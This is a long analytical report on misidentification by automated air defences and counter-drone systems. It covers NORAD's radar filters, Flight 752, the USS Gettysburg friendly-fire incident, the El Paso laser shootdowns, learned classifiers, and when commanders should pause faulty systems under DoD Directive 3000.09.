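Detections also rise when nothing in the sky has changed, as in the example, where the number of slow contacts on the screens goes from 404 to 5,008 between the two middle settings. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, saying that closer scrutiny, including better radar capabilities, might at least partly explain the sudden increase. Kirby was right to be cautious, because NORAD had changed its filters and was also looking much harder, so nobody could say how much each contributed or whether more objects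 than usual were flying.

### Three objects in three days

American fighters shot down three more objects between 10 and 12 February, within nine days of when NORAD shifted its attention. Glesby and Lackenbauer (2025) list an object over Alaska, a suspected balloon over the Yukon and an object over Lake Huron. None was transmitting its position or in contact with air traffic control. In each case NORAD followed its standard procedure and sent fighters to find and identify the radar contact, and national leaders then ordered the fighters to shoot it down.

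Officials released few other details. A ground radar picked up the Alaska object on 9 February, and fighter pilots inspected it before another aircraft shot it down the next day, according to Rev's *Pentagon holds briefing after downing flying object over Alaska Transcript* (2023). It was at 40,000 feet, a height at which airliners fly. President Biden said on 16 February that intelligence agencies thought all three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers, but this assessment did not identify any particular balloon.

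If the assessment is right, NORAD had gone from missing four surveillance balloons to helping destroy three harmless objects. The lower filter setting only made such objects easier to see. Leaders separately decided how much evidence they needed before firing, and they had reason to accept less because they had just been criticized over the Chinese balloon. They could have kept the more sensitive radar setting and required better evidence before a launch. The attempt to identify the objects shows that they wanted such evidence, but a pilot passing a small, nearly stationary balloon at several hundred knots has little time to look at it.

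### One unit or the whole network

As far as anyone has established, the wrong alignment in Iran affected one vehicle. The error was deadly within that vehicle's 12 km range, but a correctly aligned radar nearby would have shown the airliner in a different place. At 12 km, the 105-degree error put the airliner about 19 km from its real position. A command centre that compared the two radars, or checked either against the position the airliner was broadcasting, would have seen the discrepancy and had an obvious reason to investigate. The re-enactment exposed the error by making this comparison.

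NORAD could not have found its filter problem in the same way, because radars with the same filter setting discard the same objects. Their agreement is weak evidence, as it was when two Patriot batteries misjudged the F/A-18, and adding more radars with that setting would not help. The operators, like the crew at Dhahran, had nothing on their screens to question. Finding the gap requires a sighting, another kind of sensor or unfiltered data.

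A shared setting is easier to fix than a misaligned radar, since engineers can change it everywhere once they know it is wrong. Realigning one Tor does not prevent the same error when another crew moves its vehicle and skips a step. But changing a shared setting also gives every operator more harmless contacts to examine.

The problem in the Iranian case may therefore not be limited to one crew. If the Guard's procedures let a crew go into operation without checking north against a known landmark or another radar, every unit had the same weakness and this crew was the first to suffer from it. The Canadian team could not determine whether the fault was isolated or systemic. Iran's account concentrates on one operator, and only Iran's unpublished procedures and recordings could show whether that is fair.

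## 2024 to 2026: misidentification in connected air defences and counter-drone systems

On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy jets over the Red Sea and destroyed one. Investigators found that this was partly due to a software fault that other American warships shared. After the shooting down of Flight 752, by contrast, outsiders could not tell whether the fault lay with one Iranian crew or with a whole force.

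Gettysburg had far more ways to identify friendly aircraft than the isolated Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003. It had IFF, a Link 16 connection, a radar aircraft overhead and a network for sharing radar measurements, but most of these were faulty or reduced that night. The Navy released its 152-page command investigation in December 2025, together with reports on three other accidents from the same deployment. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, the Navy redacted the Gettysburg report most heavily, so some of the technical detail comes from officials and a retired captain.

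### Two launches in about a minute

The cruiser Gettysburg was the air-defence command ship for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, whose strike group was protecting shipping from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. On 21 December the strike group attacked Houthi targets for the first time, and the Houthis responded sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. A US official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air. The crew therefore had better reason to expect a missile than the Patriot crew in 2003, who feared a type of weapon that Iraq never fired.

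Air Force Times gives the main times from the investigation, apparently all in Zulu time, the military name for Coordinated Universal Time.

| Time (21 December, Zulu) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The planned strikes begin to launch |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
| Late evening | The jets return to the carrier while Gettysburg changes its watch and lands a helicopter |
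| 11:25 | Gettysburg fires at an F/A-18F; a lawyer on the strike group's staff sees friendly markings on the supposed missile |
| By 11:26 | Gettysburg fires at another F/A-18 |
| About 11:30 | Almost five minutes have passed without an order to stop |

By this timing, the launches were at about 2:25 a.m. in Yemen. Other accounts put them shortly before 2 a.m. or around 3 a.m. local time. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) treats 11:25 p.m. as local time, which is almost certainly wrong because the Navy dates the incident to 22 December.

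The jet that Gettysburg destroyed was a tanker, which had just refuelled the other jet. Its two crew members watched the missile climb and assumed it was chasing a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected. About a minute later, the crew of the other jet saw another missile turn towards them. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how the pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. All four crew members survived. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire.

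### How a friendly jet became "unknown"

An IFF reply protects an aircraft only if the computer attaches it to the right track. On the Vincennes in 1988, an operator attributed a reply to an airliner when it had probably come from somewhere else. On the Gettysburg, the opposite error was possible, because the computer could fail to match a jet with its own reply. The investigators listed "IFF not correlating with CEC" among the ship's recurring faults. CEC, the Cooperative Engagement Capability, combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks. If a reply reaches the ship but the computer can't match it to the shared track, the track doesn't show that the aircraft is friendly, even though the jet's transponder is working.

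The screens could also fail to display encrypted Mode 5 replies, or go on showing old ones. A jet approaching at 130 metres per second covers 1.3 km in ten seconds. If an IFF mark lags by that long, it appears 1.3 km behind the radar echo, and a person or a computer could easily take the two for different aircraft. (Ten seconds is only an example.)

Defense-Aerospace repeats a claim that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. It does not identify who made the count, so the figure is uncertain. If the figure is roughly right, the systems broke down about every two hours, and the crew may have come to see this as routine.

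Link 16 should have provided a separate check, because aircraft on the network regularly transmit a message (PPLI) giving their identity and position. The three-hour outage had ended more than two hours before the launches, so it can't by itself explain the mistake. But the investigators found the link had also dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours, and they listed a PPLI problem among the ship's deficiencies.

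The cruiser also reduced its main radar's coverage while the helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar that loses an aircraft and finds it again may open a new track without the old track's history. An E-2D, a carrier-based radar plane, could have tracked the jets during that time, but its radar was malfunctioning.

The sailors who took over the next watch in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs combat, did not know that IFF had failed, according to The Washington Times (2025). They saw unknown contacts and had no reason to suspect their own equipment.

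This gap in the handover mattered because an IFF fault makes a missing reply weaker evidence that a track is hostile. In a made-up example, 20 friendly jets are returning while four enemy missiles or drones approach. If IFF misses 2% of the jets, an average of 0.4 jets and all four weapons will show no reply, so about 9% of the tracks without a reply are friendly. If a fault hides half of the jets' replies, ten jets and the four weapons will show no reply, and 71% of those tracks are friendly. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will judge the tracks as if IFF were working normally.

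The new watch could have tested the equipment by interrogating a known friendly aircraft, such as the cruiser's own helicopter before it landed. A missing reply would have exposed the fault, but a valid reply would not have shown that the equipment was reliable, because the faults were intermittent.

### From "unknown" to "missile"

In 2003 Patriot's computer labelled the Tornado a missile before the crew decided anything. On Gettysburg the recorded label for both jets was "unknown", and the investigators wrote that the team in the combat information centre "believed them to be enemy anti-ship cruise missiles". It was apparently people who identified the jets as missiles, although the public record doesn't establish whether Aegis also recommended that identification.

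The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg had not taken part in planning the strikes, and its watch did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. During the evening, commanders reassigned more of the strike jets to defend the group against drones and missiles. Gettysburg's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, was surprised and called his superiors to object. By the time of the launches, observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, which made it easier to read a new contact heading for the carrier as an attack.

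Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the group was under an air-raid warning that night. By his account, the warning made the escorts responsible for shooting down anything they had not positively identified as friendly, so a jet was safe only as long as its identification worked. Eyer wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed people who knew parts of the story.

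Eyer also describes a final safeguard in which the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any launch and can't fire if it receives a valid reply. The ship can still fire if it receives no reply, so a broken IFF system removes this protection.

Engineers could reverse the rule and permit a launch only when the IFF system is known to be working and gets no reply. But a broken interrogator would then leave the ship defenceless, and a cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 25 km in only 100 seconds. A reasonable compromise would be to require one more check by voice whenever the system has recently failed, unless the missile is too close. The rule would then have to treat "no reply" and "IFF not working" as different inputs.

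Eyer's most serious claim is that the Aegis program that processes identification data had faults when the Navy delivered it to Gettysburg, and that the crew had not heard about them. He says IFF replies, PPLI messages and reports identifying aircraft by their radar emissions repeatedly got stuck in the program. If so, the crew would have thought it had three separate sources when a single fault could block all three. In 1980, one faulty circuit had similarly corrupted NORAD's messages to several command posts.

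The investigation later confirmed that IFF and PPLI were deficient, which makes Eyer a fairly credible source, but he could still be wrong about the shared cause or the stuck radar-emission reports. He also says that CEC was down and the ship had not reported it, while the published extracts describe a failure to match IFF data with CEC. Both could have happened at different times.

### Friendly markings and five minutes

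Several people had evidence that the jets were friendly. The lawyer on the carrier group's staff saw "blue tracks", the marking for friends, on an object that others had called a cruise missile. A voice then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Eyer, an operator on Gettysburg had earlier received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet, and another had recognised it by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking. He adds that somebody on the carrier announced over the air-defence circuit that the jet was a friend, but not forcefully enough to be heard over the noise.

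The investigators concluded that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They faulted these people for not giving "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake, and found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second launch.

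That last criticism is a little harsh if the blue tracks were the first warning. After seeing them, the staff had about a minute before the second launch to work out what the markings meant, find the right circuit and make themselves heard. The failure to act afterwards is harder to excuse. The battle watch captain, the officer running the watch for the strike group, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. If Gettysburg had fired at the third jet, nobody above the cruiser would have stopped it. The War Zone also reports that people called for a cease-fire but others ignored or did not hear them, so there may have been warnings even though the officer responsible for giving the order did not give it.

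The investigators attributed the mistake partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Breaking Defense describes this as relying too much on the ship's technology. Whether the mistake counts as automation bias depends on what each sailor knew. The term fits a sailor who knew of the valid Mode 5 reply and still accepted the missile label, but not one who had just come on watch and had never heard that IFF was failing. The latter needed a proper list of broken equipment at the change of watch.

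### The Navy's summary and its full report

Alongside the investigation, the Navy published a short summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025). It lists three causes: too little training together, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. Its paragraph on Gettysburg mentions no faulty equipment.

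| Subject | The Navy's summary | The investigation and officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Training together | A contributing cause | A contributing cause; the cruiser spent seven of the previous 45 days with the group |
| Speaking up | A contributing cause | A contributing cause |
| IFF | Not mentioned | Frequent failures of several types, unknown to the watch on duty |
| Link 16 | Not mentioned | Degraded for weeks, with numerous losses |
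| Radar | Not mentioned | Cruiser's coverage reduced, radar plane's set faulty |
| Aegis software | Not mentioned | An IFF fault on ships across the fleet |

The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) goes further and states that no mechanical failures contributed, but describes the IFF and radar malfunctions a few paragraphs later. A software fault isn't mechanical in the narrow sense, which may explain part of the contradiction, but the wording is misleading.

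Even so, the evidence on training is strong. A shortage of supply tankers on the US East Coast had cut a ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days. One staff member complained that they never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. Gettysburg then spent nearly 60% of its time at sea apart from the carrier and did not arrive in the Red Sea until 18 December. Crews who had practised together would have been more likely to know how the jets returned to the carrier and to recognise the voice telling them to stop.

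The evidence of equipment faults is just as strong. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shooting. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system that lets Gettysburg work with other units, which affected tracking, identification and weapons coordination. Someone in the Navy therefore knew about the degradation weeks or months before the cruiser went into combat.

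More than 30 American warships fought in the region, and only one is known to have shot down a friendly jet there. Because the fault was widespread, this supports the Navy's emphasis on people. But the fault may have been harmless on the other ships because few of them can have had friendly jets returning during an attack, in the middle of a watch change, with their radar partly off.

A working IFF system would very probably have prevented the attack. A watch team that knew IFF was broken and telephoned the carrier before firing would probably have prevented it too. The summary is accurate about the people but misleading by omission, since a reader who saw only that page would retrain the crews and leave the software alone. The Navy started 15 training initiatives along with the software repairs.

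The investigators placed most of the blame on Hodges, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also wrote that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him. He left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him, but The Washington Times says he had finished a standard two-year tour. The Navy redacted any punishments. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk from the state of the equipment and the group's lack of practice.

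### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026. According to press reports, a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot them down, whereas a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down the Tornado in 2003. The F-15E losses are therefore not clearly a failure of automated air defences, since a pilot can misidentify another aircraft by eye or from a radio message, without any computer having labelled it.

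An official investigation could still connect the loss to a rule, for example by finding that a ground station had marked the F-15Es as hostile and sent that label to the pilot over a data link. It might equally find that the pilot ignored a correct display. Without such findings, the case is evidence only of a failure to tell friends from enemies.

### Drones and the lasers near El Paso

Unlike the crewed aircraft over the Red Sea, a drone has nobody aboard to plead over the radio, and its operator may be hundreds of kilometres away and unaware that anyone is aiming at it. According to Business Insider, a German warship mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in February 2024, but the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

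Accounts conflict about the use of a counter-drone laser near El Paso, Texas, in February 2026. They disagree on what the first target was and whether the laser hit it. Until this is settled, nobody can say which part of the system failed. If the target was a hostile drone, the sensors and the crew may both have been right. If it was harmless, either the sensor data could not distinguish it from a hostile drone or the crew fired without waiting for data that could.

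A later incident that month is clearer. An American crew shot down a drone that belonged to the US border agency. The sensors had detected the drone, but detection doesn't reveal who owns it. Two drones of the same model look the same on radar or camera, whoever is flying them, so a better picture would not have settled whose it was.

The border agency could have identified the drone as its own. Poor coordination therefore looks like the most important failure, as it was when the Iranian military had cleared Flight 752 but the missile crew apparently did not know. How much blame the operators share depends on facts such as whether they had a list of friendly flights and whether they called anyone before firing. The mistake was mostly theirs if they ignored a current list, but a more careful crew might also have fired if no such list reached them. The incidents led the authorities to close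 airspace in the area.

### Written rules and learned classifiers

Counter-drone crews face many small objects that differ in shape and behaviour, and writing a rule for each is tedious. A learned classifier is a program that instead derives its criteria from examples. Engineers give it thousands of tracks that people have labelled "aircraft", "missile", "drone" or "bird", and it adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels.

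A learned classifier can close some of the gaps in written rules. For example, a rule might set separate limits for speed and dive angle, each wide enough for every known anti-radiation missile. If the fast missiles all dive steeply and the slow ones all dive gently, the rule will still accept a slow, steep dive, although no missile flies that way, and will label an aircraft diving that way as a missile. A classifier can learn the connection between speed and angle from examples. An engineer could also write the connection into a rule, but only after noticing it, and with twenty measurements instead of two there are far too many connections to notice.

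It does not help when the inputs themselves are too poor. In the toy system described earlier, a returning fighter with a dead transponder and an incoming missile gave the same four yes/no answers. A learned classifier that sees only those answers must also treat them alike. Its output will depend on its examples. If engineers trained it on 1,000 missiles and 1,000 such fighters, and 900 of the missiles but only 100 of the fighters gave those four answers, it will call the object a missile with 90% confidence. At an air base where only one silent object in a hundred is a missile, the correct figure is

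(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8%.

The program would badly mislead the crew despite having learned its examples correctly, because the mix of objects had changed. Engineers can correct the output if they know the new mix, but in a war they often don't know it.

The completeness criteria for written rules are also much less useful for a classifier that always picks the most likely label, because it meets them automatically. If its only labels are "aircraft", "missile" and "drone", it will label a balloon as one of the three. It has no blank rows like those in the toy system's table, so an analyst has to look for missing kinds of examples instead, and must already suspect what they are.

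NORAD's speed filters show how this could happen. If engineers had trained a classifier on the filtered tracks, it would have had almost no balloons to learn from. It would have missed balloons as the old rule did, and no one would have documented the flaw.

Gettysburg's faults would cause similar trouble. A classifier trained on recordings from ships with working IFF would learn to tell friends from enemies by whether they reply. On a ship whose IFF had failed, it would make the same mistake as the written rule, perhaps while reporting high confidence. A fairly good remedy is to delete the IFF replies from some of the training examples so that the program learns to use speed and flight path as well. But somebody has to think of an IFF failure beforehand, and that person could also have written a rule for it.

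Overall test scores can hide these gaps. In a test with 10,000 tracks, of which 30 are friendly jets with failed transponders, a classifier that gets all 30 wrong and everything else right scores 99.7%. Even if it gets all 30 right, the sample is too small to rule out an error rate of almost 10% on such jets at the usual 95% confidence level (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testers would need about 300 such jets with no errors to lower that limit to 1%. Buyers should therefore ask for the results and number of examples for each dangerous kind of case before giving much weight to the overall score.

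Learned classifiers are also repaired differently from rule-based systems. When the RAF inquiry found Patriot's missile criteria too broad, it could recommend narrower ones, and an engineer could read the new limits and see which aircraft they would exclude. The equivalent repair for a learned classifier is to remove the missiles that Iraq did not own from the training examples and retrain it. This may work just as well, but retraining can also change how the classifier identifies unrelated tracks, so testers have to check those again.

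The two methods can work together. A learned classifier could judge what kind of object a track is, while written rules forbid a launch inside a friendly corridor or require a telephone call when IFF is down. Engineers can also let the classifier answer "none of these" when a track differs too much from its examples, but they have to choose the limit. If it is too strict, the crew has to identify hundreds of harmless tracks by hand, and if it is too loose, the classifier will confidently label kinds of objects that were not in its examples.

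## Pausing, restricting or repairing a system after a failure

Engineers may need months to rewrite a rule or retrain a classifier. In the meantime, commanders have to decide whether to switch the faulty system off, restrict what it may do, or let it run as before. They often have to make this decision before anyone knows why the system failed.

### What commanders did after past failures

NORAD kept its missile-warning network running after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, relying on backup computers for about five months during the repairs. Switching the network off was hardly practical, because it would have left the country without reliable warning of a real attack.

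In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985) told Congress on GAO's behalf that the repairs had cost more than $16 million but that false events "have not stopped". The computers at NORAD and the other command posts still processed some data differently, so two posts could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had known about these differences since 1980 and had resolved about half of them. GAO had recommended replacing the computers in 1978, and in 1982 the Department of Defense promised new ones by 1987, but by 1985 the earliest date had slipped to 1992.

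Keeping the network running was right, but it removed much of the pressure to finish the work. In 1982 a House committee asked for quarterly progress reports. The department thought that was "a little much", and Bowsher found no evidence that it had sent any.

Patriot batteries also stayed in service after one of them shot down the Tornado on 23 March 2003. If Hawley is right, the order to keep launchers on standby to restrain the automatic mode came before the loss of the F/A-18 on 2 April and failed to prevent it. The Army's later limits on automatic firing came after both losses. The exact dates and wording of the wartime orders have not been established. The Defense Science Board mentions none of these orders in its public summary, so the sequence of events depends mostly on Hawley's account.

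Britain briefly stopped flying Watchkeeper, an unarmed surveillance drone that Thales built for the British Army. Its operators pick waypoints on a map and the drone flies itself between them. In October 2014, as one was landing in Wales, its computer wrongly registered that it had touched down when it was still 10 to 15 feet above the runway, and pitched the nose down. According to FlightGlobal, precautions the crew had taken because of the weather caused the error. An object dropped from 15 feet lands in about a second, so nobody could have intervened.

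The Ministry of Defence published its *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) 22 months later. By then a second drone had crashed, at Boscombe Down in November 2015. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’* attributes both crashes to bad weather and software flaws, and reports that the head of the Defence Safety Authority, which investigates British military accidents, no longer considered the fleet fit for all weathers. New software would have solved only part of the problem, because the Defence Safety Authority (2016) also found that the unit flying the second drone had too little supervision, had not followed all its flying orders, and kept such poor records that investigators couldn't tell which of its people were in current practice.

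Two more Watchkeepers crashed on 3 February and 24 March 2017. *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (The Register, 2017) quotes the ministry as saying that it paused flying "for a short period" during its initial investigations and then resumed flight trials. Any pause after the February crash must have ended by 24 March, when the second drone crashed. The ministry's statement to a news site is weak evidence of how it decided to resume. Janes reports that ice in an airspeed probe caused the February crash, and that a former head of the safety authority criticised both Thales and the ministry for not fully understanding how Watchkeeper worked. If they didn't fully understand it in 2017, they resumed too early, although the risk was modest because the drones carried no weapons and the crashes hurt nobody. After a later crash off Cyprus, Forces News reported another "temporary pause" but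 no grounding of the fleet.

After counter-drone lasers were fired near El Paso in February 2026, the authorities restricted other aircraft instead of the weapon. *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Michigan Public, reports that the US border agency fired a counter-drone laser near Fort Bliss without coordinating with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA closed the airspace around El Paso's airport for a few hours, and airlines cancelled flights. About two weeks later, the military shot down one of the border agency's own drones with a laser, and the FAA closed a smaller area around Fort Hancock. The Texas Tribune reports that the second closure did not affect commercial flights.

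The closures protected airline passengers from the beam, but the crews kept the laser and still didn't know whose drones were in the air, so they could hit another friendly drone. Members of Congress blamed poor operator training and a lack of coordination between agencies.

The Pentagon's best-documented later step on counter-drone weapons was mainly about speed. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, and puts one task force in charge of coordinating weapons safety reviews. This coordination may help the services learn from each other's tests. But the memo doesn't change the rules on operational use, so it doesn't itself require a crew to call the border agency before firing.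 Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

### Reasons to stop

Commanders have the most reason to stop a system when they don't know why it failed. After a Patriot battery shot down a friendly jet, a commander who didn't know the cause had to assume that any returning flight was in danger. Knowing that Patriot's computer misclassified descending jets as anti-radiation missiles would have let the commander warn crews and pilots about that one situation.

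The danger grows when every unit runs the same software. In 2003 about 60 Patriot units operated for 30 days (1,800 unit-days in all) and made two wrong shootdowns, or one per 900 unit-days. At that rate, a single unit had a 97% chance of making none in the 30 days (e^(−30/900) ≈ 0.97). Nearly every battery commander could therefore truthfully report no wrong shootdowns, even though a pilot who flew past many batteries faced the risk from all of them. If the fault was in the shared software, switching off only the battery that fired would have removed about a sixtieth of the danger.

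Commanders can sometimes warn crews about a fault instead of stopping the system, but only if the crews can notice the fault and react in time. At Dhahran in 1991 the screen showed no missile, so a more careful crew would not have seen one either. A Watchkeeper operator who understood the landing fault would still have had only a second to react.

### Reasons to carry on

The harm done by switching off a defence depends heavily on the threat it protects against. Officials told Congress that they had detected more than 27,000 drones close to the southern US border in the last six months of 2024, almost 150 a day. Cartels use drones there to carry drugs and watch patrols. A week without anti-drone lasers would let some of this continue, but it would do much less harm than a week without missile defence during a war.

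Crews may also do the work worse by hand when a system is paused. If they lose skill by only watching a computer, as Hawley and Mares warned, a sudden pause gives them the whole job when they are out of practice.

Some faults appear only when the system is running. NORAD reproduced its false missile counts of June 1980 by running the same configuration again, which caused a second bomber alert. Engineers could probably have learned as much without an alert by recording the outgoing messages instead of sending them to the command posts. They could test a Patriot battery in a similar way by disabling its launchers and counting the mistakes its computer makes as it labels real aircraft. The battery couldn't intercept anything during the test, so this is sensible only where another battery covers the same area.

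### Nine missiles and three aircrew

The figures from 2003 allow a rough comparison between what happened and a full shutdown. The batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles and killed three allied aircrew. A shutdown for the whole war would have spared the three and left all nine missiles unopposed. Continued use therefore cost fewer lives if

9 × s > 3, or s > 1/3,

where s is the average number of lives that each engagement saved. If only the eight confirmed successes count, the threshold is 3/8.

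Nobody can measure s directly, because the missiles caused no harm. It equals the chance that a missile would have hit an occupied place, multiplied by the number of people it would have killed there. The Scud at Dhahran killed 28. If a hit in 2003 had been as deadly, a 1-in-84 chance per missile would have been enough to justify continued use. With three deaths per hit, the chance would have needed to be at least 1 in 9. All nine missiles threatened areas Patriot was defending, and the crews held fire on missiles headed elsewhere, so continued use very probably saved lives compared with a full shutdown.

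The estimate is still crude. Commanders had no mistaken shootdown to react to before 23 March, and turning the batteries off after that date could have saved only the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant White. If six of the nine missiles came after 23 March (six is an invented number), each engagement would have needed to save only a sixth of a life on average to outweigh his death. The batteries shot down no more friendly aircraft after 2 April, so turning them off then would have saved nobody, but the commanders couldn't have known that.

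Chance also affects the number of shootdowns. Two are consistent with a true average of anywhere from 0.2 to 7 in such a war. At 1.5 deaths per shootdown, the threshold could have been as low as 0.04 lives per engagement or as high as 1.2.

The sum also leaves out the wounded and assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way. Iraq might have fired more missiles at troops it knew to be undefended. On the other hand, pilots who feared the batteries might have taken longer routes or fired back, as the F-16 pilot near Najaf did.

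A more basic problem is that a full shutdown is a weak alternative to compare against. Even if Patriot did more good than harm, it may not have been right to keep running it unchanged.

### Switching off part of the system

Disabling Patriot's anti-radiation missile category might have saved the two men in the Tornado, but it would not have helped White, because the system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

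| Choice for the whole war | Aircrew killed | Ballistic missiles engaged | Lives each engagement must save to beat a full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| Anti-radiation category disabled | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| Full shutdown | 0 | 0 | |

The middle row holds only if the computer would have shown the Tornado as an aircraft or an unknown. If its path also met the criteria for another kind of missile, the crew might have fired anyway. Disabling the category would also have left the batteries with no defence against a real anti-radiation missile. Iraq fired none, but commanders learned that only afterwards. If one hit on a battery would have killed ten soldiers, disabling the category was the better choice as long as commanders expected fewer than 0.2 hits in the whole war (0.2 × 10 = 2, the number of lives saved). This calculation leaves out any interceptions the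 destroyed radar would have made later.

In semi-automatic mode, a person has to order each launch. This would not have saved the Tornado, because the missile crew decided to fire. Whether it would have saved White depends on which account is right. According to Hawley, an officer readied the launchers without meaning to fire, so semi-automatic mode would have prevented the launch. According to Central Command's summary, the command post ordered the launch, so a person had already given the order this mode requires.

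Crews react more slowly when they work by hand. Suppose that automatic mode lets 5% of missiles through and a hurried crew working by hand lets through 20%. Against nine missiles, the crew would let through 1.35 more on average (1.8 − 0.45). Even if working by hand had prevented both shootdowns and the three deaths they caused, it would have saved lives overall only if each extra missile killed fewer than 2.2 people on average (3 / 1.35). The percentages are invented, but the comparison is much closer than the one with a full shutdown.

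A restriction can also create a new hazard, as in Hawley's account of the standby order. The launchers were on standby but the computer was still in automatic mode, so bringing the launchers to readiness was the last step before a launch. Commanders had changed one setting, apparently without working out how it would interact with the other.

Limits on place, weather or running time work well if someone knows what the fault depends on. A battery can hold fire inside a return corridor, but this only protects pilots who use the corridor. Keeping Watchkeeper out of bad weather would have avoided some of the conditions in which it crashed. At Dhahran, a limit on running time would have worked because the error grew with every hour the system ran. None of these limits would help against a fault that occurs at random.

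Going back to earlier software requires a version that lacks the fault and can still do the job. NORAD had such a version on its backup computers, but Patriot probably did not in 1991. If Skeel is right about the two clock conversions, the older Patriot program would have had no growing timing error, but it would also have lacked the changes that helped Patriot cope with fast missiles.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

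The main American policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Patriot's automatic mode fits this definition even though a person can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but its computer may find, identify and rank them first.

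Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that this phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the situation. On a narrow reading, a command post that accepts a wrong missile label and orders a launch has exercised its judgment. But the directive also requires displays that give clear feedback on the system's status and training that covers its limitations. Patriot crews in 2003 had too little of either.

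The testing rules fit the failures in this history fairly well. Before fielding, a system must go through realistic tests, including a search for unexpected behaviour. After its first operational tests, engineers must check that later changes haven't weakened critical safety features. If the Pentagon's test director orders it, they must also test each new "operating state" and may have to retest the whole system when the ways of moving between states change. Moving a launcher from standby to ready seems to be a change of this kind. But in 2003 commanders changed a procedure, not the software, and it is unclear whether that would count as a change to the system under the directive.

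The armed services must also watch for changes in the operating environment that call for new tests. That duty would have applied when the Army kept Patriot in one place for days, or when it used criteria covering anti-radiation missiles worldwide in a war with Iraq.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, so Patriot and Aegis probably don't need this approval. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the approval requirement in an urgent case, but the waiver doesn't cover the directive's testing section.

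The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons. It would exclude an American equivalent of Watchkeeper, and probably a warning network like NORAD's. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The cases here support that view, since the wrong label often arose well before anything reached a launcher.

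The directive does not specify when a system already in service must be stopped. Its principles for artificial intelligence (AI) call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but do not specify who should use that ability or when. The directive also defines reducing failures as bringing wrong engagements down to an acceptable level, and explicitly not as avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets". A commander could therefore cite it to justify either restricting a system or continuing to use it.

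Its status in December 2026 is a little uncertain. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No public report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can safely rely on. The Pentagon may have issued an update without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine that way in April.

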